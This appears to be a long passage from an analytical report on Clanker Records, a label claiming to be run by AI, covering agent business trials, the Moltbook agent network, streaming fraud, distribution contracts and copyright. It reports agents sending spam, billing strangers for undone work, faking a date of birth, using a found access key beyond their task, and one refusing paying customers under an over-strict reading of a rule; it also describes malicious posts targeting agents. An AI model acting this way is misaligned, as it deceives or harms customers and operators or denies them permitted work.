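Newer models do better in simulations than the ones behind the radio stations and Luna's first months. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run an imaginary vending machine business for a year and scores it on the money in its account at the end. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,514.70 over five runs, about 42% more than the $10,936.76 average of Claude Opus 4.7, the model behind Thinking Frequencies. But Claude Opus 5, also newer, beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, far less than the variation between runs.

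Agents have found it harder to win real customers. Saul, the agent that made 1,129 tool calls in a day, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and took over an iPhone app with 61 users. It was told to grow the business as much as possible. By the end, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the balance had fallen from $350 to $250.50.

The company then repeated the test with seven leading models, giving each one $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Their combined revenue was again zero. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) counts 2,797 spam emails. An agent running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from Hacker News and emailed them so aggressively that one recipient complained in public. Another, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

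Both agents were doing outreach, which is also how Clanker Records came to notice. They easily found addresses and wrote messages but failed to stop when they should have. An operator who wanted a label's agent to write to a few well-chosen journalists would be wise to put a limit in its instructions. A label without staff also still has operating costs. The seven agents spent around $360 on real-world transactions and about $2,800 on running the models, nearly eight times as much.

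Andon Labs published the most recent trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 5 December 2026. In it, agents come up with their own business ideas and try to make a profit from real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours, and all fifteen companies lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per company | Smallest and largest loss |
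|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first because it did the least. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra spent only $65 per company on advertising. It also read a rule about delivering within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away customers who wanted to pay. Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

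Only Fable sold steadily. Its funeral-programme printing business brought in $338 from two orders, the most of any of its companies, but still lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. All twelve sales in the trial came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

These agents did more on their own than their predecessors. Andon Labs admitted in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its staff. Sixteen months later, agents took only days to invent companies, build their websites, buy advertising and serve a few customers. Newer agents therefore seem better at operating a business, though not yet at making one profitable. The trials differ too much in length, money and rules to show a precise trend. Most human founders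 would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so a loss over that period doesn't necessarily make a company a bad one.

Andon Market has been running longer. In September, Slashdot linked to an article by the news site SFGate about a visit to the shop, and its headline described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. This was only one visit, but it is consistent with the other results.

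The rules of the December trial also limit what we can learn from it about Clanker Records. Andon Labs banned cold outreach, meaning messages to people who haven't asked for them. That presumably ruled out emailing trade publications unprompted, the one method that worked for the label. An email that cost almost nothing to send got it an article on MusicRadar and two posts from Alan Cross. None of the fifteen companies is known to have done as well with the press, though reporters did write about them as a group.

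### Labels that put a person in front

Most people who run labels full of AI artists have made the opposite choice. Zinstrel finds two models among them: one creator with many personas, and one label with many creators. RyRy Records, where Ryan Caplinger builds all fifteen acts, follows the first. The Fader notes that the famous producer Timbaland has also started an AI label.

At these labels, a person makes the decisions and uses software for much of the work. Andon Market reverses those roles, with people carrying out what the software decides. The difference can be hard to see from outside. Caplinger could hand the press emails and accounts to an agent without listeners noticing, and an operator could write all of Clanker Records' emails and sign them as an AI.

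The labels benefit from different stories, though. Zinstrel describes the founders as "charismatic creators" who are building their operations from scratch, and a charismatic founder has reason to stay visible even when a program does most of the work. Clanker Records became news because it appeared to have no founder, so its operator, if it has one, would make the label much less newsworthy by stepping forward. This doesn't make the label's claim false, but both kinds of label have a motive to describe the division of labour in whichever way suits them.

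### The jobs an agent could have done for Clanker Records

By May 2026 an agent could plausibly have done nearly all of the label's office work. Planning a single release and dividing a small budget are easier than fitting out a shop, and building a website with a countdown is routine for a coding agent. An agent would need only a web search, an email account and a link to write to Music Ally and answer its reply. Luna ran Andon Market's social media, so a label's agent could also have managed posts once somebody had opened the accounts.

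The case that an agent can do the bookkeeping is weaker. Luna could see the shop's bank account and sales data, but that doesn't show that it could keep accurate accounts. It forgot its own handbook, so it could also have forgotten an invoice. Clanker Records may have had very few transactions to track, since it had one album and perhaps no sales.

The trials also show what people did before and during each run:

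| Trial | Starting money | What people supplied | What people did during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio stations | $20 each | A station, control of its finances and an instruction | Gave no guidance, according to The Decoder |
| Andon Market | About $100,000 | A lease, a bank account, email, a phone system and a goal | Served customers, set up equipment and answered Luna's questions |
| Saul | $350 | A computer, a bank account, a card, an email address, a working app and an instruction | Let it run for 24 hours |
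| Seven-model test | $300 each | A computer, financial tools and an instruction | Voided the false invoices |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 each | A bank account, a debit card, payment software, web hosting, a browser and email | Received requests for help |

In every case, people chose the goal, put up the money, provided the accounts or tools and paid for the model. No agent started with nothing and got a bank account on its own. Clanker Records would have needed at least a mailbox, a web address and access to a model, and no documented trial suggests that an agent got those without an operator.

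Human intervention varied much more. The radio stations apparently ran for months without guidance, while Luna could consult a board and had Stamm to plug in the router. In the December trial, Andon Labs' rules allowed no human help, yet Astra filed 21 requests for it and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent and completed tasks that the other models sent to a person, but it twice entered a made-up date of birth in a sign-up form. Fable refused to do this because it would be "a false statement about identity".

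An AI agent has no date of birth, so if a form requires one, the agent can only give up, ask a person or lie. If Clanker Records' agent met such a form in the spring of 2026, the claim of "no humans in the operational chain" could have stayed true only if the agent gave up or lied.

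## Releasing an album to AI agents first

Clanker Records had a finished album and a website but still needed an audience, and it planned to release its music to AI agents a week before people. How much the agents would get early is slightly unclear. Simpson writes that the album would go to agents first, but Cross's first post refers to "the above track", so agents may have had only one song to discuss.

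The AI-only social network that Cross calls "Molt" is almost certainly Moltbook, though this is an inference because neither he nor Simpson gives the full name. "Molt" was also an old nickname for assistants that run on OpenClaw, the program behind Claw.fm's musicians. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, uses it that way when he describes the site as "Facebook for your Molt". Other services used the name too. Feedbagel's *moltdj* describes a music platform where OpenClaw agents create content and earn money from it. The album could have been released there, but Moltbook better fits Cross's description of a social network.

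### How an agent joins Moltbook

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents start posts on topic boards, comment on other posts and vote on them. Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched the site on 28 January 2026 and has said that AI wrote all the code. Willison's account of the site gives three steps for joining:

1. The owner, as Moltbook calls the operator, sends the agent a link to a skill file and tells it to follow the instructions.
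2. The agent registers an account through Moltbook's API and sends its owner a claim link.
3. The owner posts a message on X, formerly Twitter, to verify that the agent is theirs.

The third step is meant to involve a person. If Clanker Records had a verified account, it was claimed through a message from an X account. The agent could have sent that message itself if its operator had given it access to X, because the message proves only that the sender controls the X account.

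An agent also needs something to prompt it to read the site. Moltbook's skill file instructs the agent to add a Moltbook check to its recurring tasks. If at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent fetches a page of instructions from Moltbook and follows them. That allows up to 42 visits a week. Schlicht has put the interval closer to half an hour, which would allow about 336. On either schedule, an agent had plenty of chances to come across a new album.

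The agent's next step would depend partly on its owner. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of security risks on Moltbook, explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, including one called SOUL.md. An owner could describe their agent as a lifelong hip-hop fan, or tell it to praise anything from Clanker Records, and readers would see its enthusiastic comments but not the instructions behind them.

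### The people behind the accounts

Moltbook's count of registered agents rose enormously in its first few days and then levelled off.

| Date in 2026 | Registered agents | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 32,912 | 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments |
| Around 1 February | 1.5 million | About 17,000 human owners |
| March | 2.8 million | Just under 200,000 agents verified by their owners |
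| 6 June | 2,895,874 | 206,839 agents verified by their owners |

On 30 January, these agents outnumbered posts by more than ten to one, so at least nine in ten had never written a post.

Wiz, a cybersecurity company, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. It found that anyone could read the site's database, including 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Nothing limited how many accounts one person could register. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that one researcher had an agent register a million accounts. If Wiz's total included that million, the other accounts would average about 29 per owner.

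Wiz also found that a person could post directly to the site and have the post appear as an agent's. Anyone could also edit existing posts, but Moltbook fixed that within hours, three months before the CWA album, so it didn't affect anything agents may have written about the music. The problem of people posting as agents lasted longer. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns in February that, at their peak, produced around 5,000 posts in one minute.

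Meta then bought the site in March, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports. If Molt means Moltbook, the label launched its album for machines on a network owned by Meta. Tom’s Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* gives the March figures in the table. Over the next three months, the number of registered agents grew by only about 3%.

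Moltbook is still running in early December 2026, and Meta still owns it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The active agent count is about 6% of the number registered in June and much closer to the number that owners had verified.

Those totals work out to almost five comments per post, but a few posts get most of the attention. 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days, and only 2.3% of them had more than 50 comments. The fifteen biggest topics among those popular posts included agents' memory, the site's points system and working at night while humans sleep, but not music.

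Agents also almost never reciprocated when another agent commented on their posts, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). Threads that people had seeded drew more engagement at first but faded faster. The study traces the site's famous posts about AI consciousness to accounts with clear signs of human involvement. Much of this evidence comes from Moltbook's early weeks, and the agents' behavior may have changed by May. But if CWA got a typical reception, the week of discussion may have consisted of a few comments from agents that never replied to each other.

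### What "listening" can mean for an agent

An agent that sees a post about CWA receives text and perhaps a link. To analyse the sound, it would have to follow the link, download a recording and use an audio tool.

It could write a review without doing any of that. A language model can recognise the parody from the band's name and the album title, since its training data will have included a great deal about N.W.A. With the lyrics as well, it could discuss the rhymes and jokes quite competently, as a person might review a play from the script. It would have no direct information about the beats or the voices, though it could pick up opinions about them from other agents' comments.

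Some agents can extract words from a recording without being shown how. Willison mentions an OpenClaw agent that received a voice message, converted the file to another format, found an OpenAI access key and used it to transcribe the message with a speech-recognition model. This works well for voice messages, where the words are nearly all that matters, but transcribing a rap track would give the agent only the lyrics.

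An agent can also use ordinary audio software to estimate a track's tempo, key, loudness and balance of high and low frequencies. The agent might call a song menacing because it has a slow tempo, a minor key and a lot of bass, and that description might be right. But songs with the same measurements can sound very different, and these measurements wouldn't show that a rapper sounded bored.

An audio-language model takes in the sound itself. Like a song generator, it uses an encoder to compress the recording into short frames. Another layer converts the frames into the form a language model uses for words. The model then processes the recording with a written question and generates an answer. Developers train such models on recordings paired with descriptions, or with questions and answers, so they learn which patterns go with a distorted guitar or a choir.

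This is the closest an agent comes to hearing, but a model that receives the sound may not make much use of it. Zang and colleagues tested this in *Are You Really Listening?* (2025). They gave MuChoMusic, a set of multiple-choice questions about pieces of music, to language models that couldn't receive audio. The best one answered 56.4% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, and matched or beat most of the audio-language models. The wording of the questions and options evidently gave a lot away. The audio models also scored well above chance when the researchers replaced the music with random noise.

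The second half of the study is more encouraging, because it found that the audio models could use the sound when the text didn't help. Zang and colleagues measured how easily a text-only model could guess each answer, then used those measurements to create more plausible wrong options. On this harder version, the text-only models fell to chance, and the audio models did worse when noise replaced the music. The audio models tested are now old, and newer ones probably process sound better, but they can still guess from the text.

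An agent could review music without processing any of the audio, because a reviewer chooses what to discuss and can avoid anything that depends on the sound. Even a fluent and perceptive review therefore wouldn't show that the agent had done so. This is a problem for Cross's report that bots were reviewing the music they "hear", though he sensibly put that word in quotation marks.

Anyone who could reach the agents could easily test this by posting CWA's title and lyrics with a recording of a string quartet and seeing whether the reviews changed. If an agent praised the drumming, that praise could not have come from the recording. They could also ask the agents about details found only in the real recording, such as when a second voice comes in.

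Security is another reason for agents to stick to the text. 10a Labs classified about 18% of the posts in its collection as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The malicious ones, about 1.5% of the total, included attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run commands on their owners' computers. 10a Labs acknowledges that the "manipulative" category may be too broad, but a security expert checked the posts that the classifier had marked as malicious. A careful owner would tell their agent not to download files that strangers recommend, which would include an album from an unknown label.

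### Why a site can't admit only agents

Clanker Records' preview page had a CAPTCHA meant to keep people out, and it ejected Music Ally. Actually keeping people out is much harder, because a website can't detect who is at the other end of a connection. It receives requests, usually with a secret key that identifies the account. Anyone who has the key can use it, and a request typed by a person can look the same as one written by an agent.

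At first Moltbook didn't check whether posters were AI agents. In February it added a reverse CAPTCHA, in which the poster must quickly solve a maths problem about lobsters written in garbled text. A language model can do this much faster than a person. But 10a Labs notes that people can get past the test by hand or with a language model's help, and the second method is easy to automate. A person writes the post, a script sends the puzzle to a model, and the post appears under the agent's name. Passing the test therefore shows at most that the poster has access to a language model, as most people with a computer now do.

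Even a perfect test for AI agents would not show who wrote a review. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that people can ask their AI to post anything, from something on a topic it chooses to a text they wrote themselves. In the second case, a genuine agent could pass the test and publish a person's review of the album.

The people behind 1F916, another forum for agents, acknowledge that humans can post there. Their welcome message, which Rheingold (2026) shared on the social network Mastodon in August, describes AI agents as the forum's citizens but includes a note to human visitors that "nothing at the door stops you from posting by hand".

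A site could prevent outsiders from posting by running every agent on its own computers and writing all of their instructions. But the site's owners would then operate the whole audience and decide what sort of listeners it contained.

The label's week of exclusivity had a similar weakness. If an agent can download a song, the agent's owner can usually play the file, so a person could have asked an agent to save the album and heard it a week early. Nobody has reported doing this, but that may be due to low demand for the album more than to its security.

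### Bot plays on streaming services

When agents play a song on Moltbook, it has little effect on other musicians. On commercial streaming services, however, plays from bots count as artificial streaming. The law firm Venable (2026) explains that these services pool royalties and distribute them according to use, so fake plays can take money from legitimate creators.

Take a service with a royalty pool of $1,000,000 and 100 million plays in a month. Each play earns one cent:

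$1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = $0.01

If one million of those plays come from bots, they divert $10,000 to whoever collects the royalties on the songs that the bots played:

1,000,000 × $0.01 = $10,000

Without the bots, the other 99 million plays would have shared the whole pool, at about 1.01 cents each. An artist with 100,000 real plays therefore gets $1,000 instead of $1,010. Few artists would notice a loss of that size, which helps make the fraud attractive. Real services use more complicated formulas, but any system that pays by share of plays has this weakness.

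Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, says that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day and that on peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, press release, 13 October). Venable cites an April figure of nearly 75,000 a day from a service it doesn't name, presumably Deezer. If so, the number rose by about a fifth in six months.

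People don't seem to play these tracks much. They account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In the example above, AI music would get 1 to 3 million plays. If 85% were fake, those 850,000 to 2.55 million plays would be worth $8,500 to $25,500. This is a rough illustration, since the two percentages may cover different periods. Deezer also doesn't pay royalties on the manipulated streams it detects, so fraudsters collect only on the ones it misses.

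At that rate of fraud, genuine plays of AI music would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) similarly reports that synthetic music makes up a third of new uploads but less than 0.5% of listening.

The 85% figure counts streams, not uploaders, so it doesn't quite show that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud, as Wendel concludes. A few people with many bots could be responsible for most of the fake plays, while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that hardly anyone hears.

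Clanker Records said openly that its first listeners would be bots, and it planned to reach them on a network that doesn't pay royalties for plays. Nobody would lose money or mistake the audience for people. No report accuses the label of fraud.

That would change if the label sent the same agents to play the album on Deezer. Those plays would be artificial because no person had chosen to listen, even if every agent used an excellent audio-language model to process the whole album. It seems different when someone asks an agent to put on music while they cook, because that person has chosen to listen.

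Claw.fm is a harder case because the station is open about being for agents but divides its royalty pool by number of plays. Unless it has a safeguard, someone with several agents could have one release songs and the others play them all day, which would take money from the other artists.

An honest AI label would struggle on Deezer too. The service tags albums it identifies as AI-generated and keeps their tracks out of its recommendations. It also plans to let users hide them from search results before the end of 2026. In an Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer, 97% of people couldn't tell fully AI-generated songs from a human-made one, but 45% of streaming users wanted a way to filter them out. Some people who would enjoy CWA might therefore never come across it.

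*Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in July that Deezer planned to delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months. If agents only read an album's lyrics, Deezer could still delete it for lack of plays, and if they streamed it repeatedly, Deezer could delete it for fraud.

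## Selling the album: accounts, contracts and copyright

Deezer could not have deleted the CWA album unless a distributor had delivered it, and distributors want to know who their clients are. Several publish terms that show what Clanker Records would have had to supply.

### From finished files to royalties

The American distributor Symphonic (2026) has especially strict terms for its Starter plan. It updated them on 11 May, four days before CWA's release date for people. A new client agrees to the terms, pays $29.99 for the year and goes through an identity check, which may require a driving licence or passport. Symphonic accepts no recordings until the client passes. The client then owns the account and guarantees every promise in the contract "in his/her own individual capacity".

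An operator with a passport could get this far, but the plan accepts only recordings on which the client is "the main artist who is performing". If the email is true, no person performs on CWA's album, so the operator would have to claim to be CWA.

Other distributors ask for less at the start. Cage Riot, a small distributor, has users state that they are at least eighteen and legally able to make a contract. DistroKid accepts users as young as thirteen with the consent of a parent or guardian, according to terms quoted in *Minors must have the authorization of their legal guardians* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), on a site where volunteers annotate such documents. An agent could tick either box, but it has no age to declare.

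| Stage | What distributors typically want | Can an agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | A name, an email address and often a fee | Yes, if it has money and the distributor doesn't check identity |
| Accepting the terms | Agreement from someone the contract can bind | It can click the button, but a person or company has to be the party |
| Uploading the album | Recordings, cover art, titles and credits | Yes |
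| Disclosing AI | Answers about how AI contributed | Yes |
| Collecting royalties | A payout account, a tax form and sometimes identity documents | It can fill in the forms, but the details must belong to a person or company |

Tax is one reason for the last row. CD Baby, another distributor, asks American taxpayers for a form called a W-9 and everyone else for a version of the W-8, with separate versions for individuals and companies. Both need a taxpayer number. Without a valid W-8, CD Baby may withhold 30% of a foreign artist's US royalties, or $30 out of every $100. Unchained Music also wants a government identity document and proof of address, such as a utility bill, as it explains in Unchained Music's *Do you require KYC or identification to withdraw my royalties?* ("KYC" is short for "know your customer".)

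A label could put off some of this for a long time. DistroKid leaves the payout method and tax forms until after sign-up. Symphonic's clients can't withdraw anything until they are owed $50, which would take 5,000 plays at a cent each, and real rates are usually lower. An album that hardly anyone heard might never earn enough for the tax forms to matter. Symphonic's statements also appear 60 to 70 days after the end of each month, so any plays in May would have shown up around the start of August.

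An identity check doesn't necessarily make the label's claim false. If the operator opened and verified the account before starting the agent, that was human set-up, and the agent could still have uploaded the album by itself. But Symphonic can repeat the check at any time, and an operator who showed their passport again during the release would be intervening.

The label could also have avoided distributors, and their identity checks, by giving the album away or by selling downloads from its own website and taking payment in cryptocurrency, as Claw.fm's artists do. This would fit both the album's absence from streaming services and the claim of "no humans", but there is no evidence that it happened.

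### Would a distributor take the album?

Distributors have very different rules on AI recordings, and some of the current ones may be newer than the album. LANDR accepts AI-generated songs but limits each subscriber to twelve a month, so CWA's thirteen tracks would exceed the limit by one. It also refuses AI-generated cover songs, which would matter if CWA had kept N.W.A's words and music.

TuneCore "only distributes music created using GenAI models trained on fully licensed datasets", and applies this rule even when a model contributed only part of a track. It has approved Google's Flow Music and plans to add other tools. An agent that picked a song generator for its price or sound could therefore finish an album and only then find that TuneCore wouldn't distribute it. Whether CWA's album would qualify depends on its generator, which is unknown.

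The label's description of itself conflicts with the rules of two other distributors. Unchained Music requires "clear human creative involvement" and rejects tracks with "no meaningful human input", so it would probably reject the music if an agent repeated the press email on the upload form. iMusician doesn't currently accept any AI-generated content, because it can't yet be sure who legally owns the copyright. It adds that a commercial licence from a service like Suno doesn't override iMusician's terms.

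The joke might also cause trouble with Apple, which may hide releases that use AI misleadingly or whose titles resemble those of well-known films and other popular franchises. The CWA album's title adds one letter to *Straight Outta Compton*, which is also the title of a 2015 film about N.W.A. Apple's rule is meant for releases that mislead customers, and few people would mistake Clankers With Attitude for the original group, but a reviewer could reasonably decide either way. If Apple hides the album, the provider can't reverse the decision by resubmitting the album with corrected details.

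### Who is bound when an agent clicks "I agree"

The parties to a contract must be legal persons, meaning human beings or organisations, such as companies, that can hold rights and duties, and an AI agent is neither. In law, "agent" has an older meaning, a person who acts for somebody else and can make legally binding commitments for them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in that sense.

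The agent's click can still bind its operator, though. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 recognises contracts made through "electronic agents" as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a contract can form even if no individual looked at what the program did. So if an operator gives an agent an email account and a payment card and tells it to release an album, and the agent accepts a distributor's terms, the operator has very probably made a contract, even if they didn't know about it at the time.

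Symphonic's terms have the same result, but for a different reason. They make the account owner responsible for what anyone they let into the account does. If the agent sent bots to play CWA's album and Symphonic took it down for artificial streaming, the operator would owe a fee of $100 a track, or $1,300 in total, and could not avoid it by blaming the agent.

Air Canada tried a similar defence in 2024. Its chatbot had given a passenger the wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable for that information. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

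The law is less clear when an agent agrees to something its operator would never have accepted. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two parties' programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what that side's programmer had known and intended. That approach suited those programs because they always did the same thing in the same situation. It works less well for a language model, whose operator may have written one line of instructions and have no idea what the model will agree to. Courts could still hold the operator to the contract, since the distributor had no way of knowing that the operator would have refused the terms, but they have decided few such cases.

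California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. If somebody sued a Californian operator for defamation over a CWA lyric, the operator could still argue that the lyric was true or obviously a joke, but couldn't use the defence that nobody had told the agent to write it.

None of this makes the agent a legal person. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising it in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property or managing a company. An AI "label" couldn't own its recordings or serve as its own chief executive under such a law. In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales raised legal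 personality for AI as an option that might one day fill gaps in liability, but didn't recommend it for current systems.

### A company with no human members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a way around this in 2014 that needs no new law on AI. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners are called members and can write most of its internal rules. The plan has three steps:

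1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. They adopt an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. They leave, and the company carries on without members.

The program would control a legal person, the company, though it still wouldn't be one itself. The company could sign a distributor's contract, hold money and be sued, and no owner could give the program orders. This is the only arrangement here that might make even Cross's claim of no humans in the "chain of command" true once the founder had gone.

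Lawyers disagree about whether the third step works. Under the model LLC statute that many states follow, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, while critics such as Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would read the statutes so generously. No court has settled the question, but the critics' argument seems fairly strong because the rule looks designed to wind up abandoned companies.

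Even a valid memberless company would still need people. To get a US taxpayer number, a private company must name a "responsible party", who must be human. Symphonic's Starter plan requires an individual who performs on the record, so no company could qualify. Unchained Music's *Distribution Agreement* allows someone to sign on behalf of others, but that signer needs the authority to do so, and the company would need someone's identity document to withdraw its money. Using a company would change who owes the debts and owns the property, but a person would still have set the whole thing up.

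There is no sign that Clanker Records is such a company. If an ordinary operator runs it without a company, that operator is personally the label, whatever the email says.

### Who owns songs that nobody wrote?

If what the email says about the creative work is literally true, and no person chose a word, sound or image on the album, nobody would own the album's copyright in the United States.

The main case on whether a machine can be an author is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that an author under the Copyright Act must be human. The judges pointed out that much of the Act makes no sense if the author is a machine. Copyright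 belongs first to the author, and a machine can't own property. Copyright also normally lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it. So the case settles what happens when an applicant insists that a machine was the only author. Clanker Records makes much the same claim in its email.

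An operator who dropped that claim would need to show their own contribution, and a prompt probably wouldn't be enough. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give people enough control over the result to make them its author. Writing more prompts and trying again doesn't change this. The Office compared choosing among outputs a person can't control to tending a garden, where the plants grow by themselves.

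That weakens the copyright claims of people like Oliver McCann, who choose a song from dozens of versions. McCann's own lyrics are protected, but copyright in the sung recording is much more doubtful. A person can also have a limited copyright in a creative selection or arrangement, such as the order of the songs on an album. If CWA's running order copies N.W.A's, the operator may not have even this limited copyright.

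If the operator thought of the parody, the email's claim is false. But the idea alone wouldn't give the operator any rights in the songs, because US copyright doesn't protect ideas, names or titles.

British law, by contrast, names an author for literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is "the person by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation" of the work are undertaken, and the copyright lasts for 50 years. That person is probably the operator, though the developer of the song generator could also claim to be the author. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court decided that the author of the images in a video game was the man who had designed it, not the player whose moves produced each frame. An operator who types a goal and waits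 is a little like that player, which may weaken the operator's claim.

Recordings have their own rule. Their author is the producer, which means whoever made the arrangements for the recording, and the recording needn't be original in the way a song must be. The result for an album without human creative choices would be roughly this:

| Part of the album | United States | United Kingdom, May 2026 |
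|---|---|---|
| Lyrics and music | No copyright | Probably the operator's, for 50 years |
| Recordings | No copyright | Probably the operator's, for 70 years after release |
| Cover art | No copyright | Probably the operator's, for 50 years |
| Band name, title and the joke | No copyright | Normally no copyright |

The first and third rows of the British column are less certain than they look. Courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a work without a human author could meet that test. In a March 2026 report, the government also proposed removing section 9(3), which would end protection for wholly computer-generated works but keep it for works people make with AI's help. That would require a change to the Act, and the section still applied when CWA's album was due out. Repealing it wouldn't affect the rule on recordings.

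It is unclear in both countries how much a person must contribute. *AI-Generated Music* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes human involvement as a common test across jurisdictions but the amount required as "far from settled".

### What the boast costs the label

If the label's press email is true, the label has no copyright to enforce in the United States, and anyone there could copy *Straight Outta Crompton*, sell it and keep the money. The label could still object if somebody stole unreleased files from its computer or broke a contract with it. If it claimed copyright anyway, the other side could quote the email in reply.

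The same sentence would cause trouble with a distributor such as Symphonic, whose clients promise that they own or control all the rights in what they upload, including the recordings, songs and artwork. If those are free for anyone to use, the promise is at best misleading. Symphonic also looks for unlicensed uses of its clients' music on social media and collects money for them, but only for recordings that are "one hundred percent (100%) owned and controlled by Client" and contain nothing from the public domain. If Clanker Records' claim is true, its recordings meet neither condition.

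The label could still earn ordinary streaming royalties on an album it couldn't stop others from copying, because services pay distributors under contracts and don't usually check the copyright in every song first.

In Britain the operator probably has rights but would have to come forward to use them. A lawsuit over a pirated copy would require proof of who arranged for the recording to be made. The label could therefore win only by identifying the person or company behind it, despite being known for its claim that no humans are involved.

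### What the AI labels describe

By the end of 2026, an album like CWA's would also come under several systems for telling listeners about AI, most of them introduced after its release. On 10 July, the global recording industry body IFPI, its American counterpart the RIAA and several other organisations announced two voluntary labels for tracks. RIAA's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program To Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) applies "AI-Generated" to recordings made entirely by AI, and "AI-Assisted" to those in which musicians made only limited use of it. CWA's album, as the record label described it, is plainly AI-Generated. McCann's songs, which have lyrics written by a person but are sung and played by a program, don't fit either description very well.

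Since January 2026, Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, has prohibited music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, as well as AI tools that impersonate other artists or styles. It would have been a natural place for a small label to sell an odd parody album, but CWA's album seems to break the first rule and perhaps the second. CMS doubts how well Bandcamp can enforce the ban, because it appears to rely on people reporting tracks and most listeners can't tell when music is AI-made. Clanker Records would be easier to identify, since it openly claims that no humans are involved.

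Apple Music introduced optional AI tags in March. In an email on 20 August, it made them compulsory wherever AI created "a material portion" of the content, and said that listeners would see "Made With AI" labels later in the year (Mendes, 2026, *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content*). Record labels and distributors must tag the music they supply (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). Apple hasn't explained how it will enforce the rule or what will happen to untagged tracks (The Next Web, *Apple Music will label AI songs*).

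One of Spotify's two systems is its AI credits, which are optional and submitted through the distributor. The credits cover each role separately, so Spotify can show that a song has AI vocals and human lyrics. Music In Africa's *DistroKid introduces AI disclosure process for new music uploads* reports that DistroKid began asking artists about AI after testing these credits with Spotify. DistroKid relies on the artists' own answers and asks only about new uploads.

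The other system is the AI Persona badge, which Spotify announced in August for profiles that don't represent a real person. Artists can apply it to themselves, and Spotify adds it to profiles whose names and pictures look like photorealistic AI-generated people. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, gives the Velvet Sundown as an example of the kind of case that prompted the badge. It was a fake band whose creators circulated AI-generated photos of its members. Spotify leaves badged artists out of its recommendations by default. It might not badge CWA if the profile showed cartoon robots, since they aren't photorealistic. Spotify is also starting with artists above a certain audience size, which CWA may never reach.

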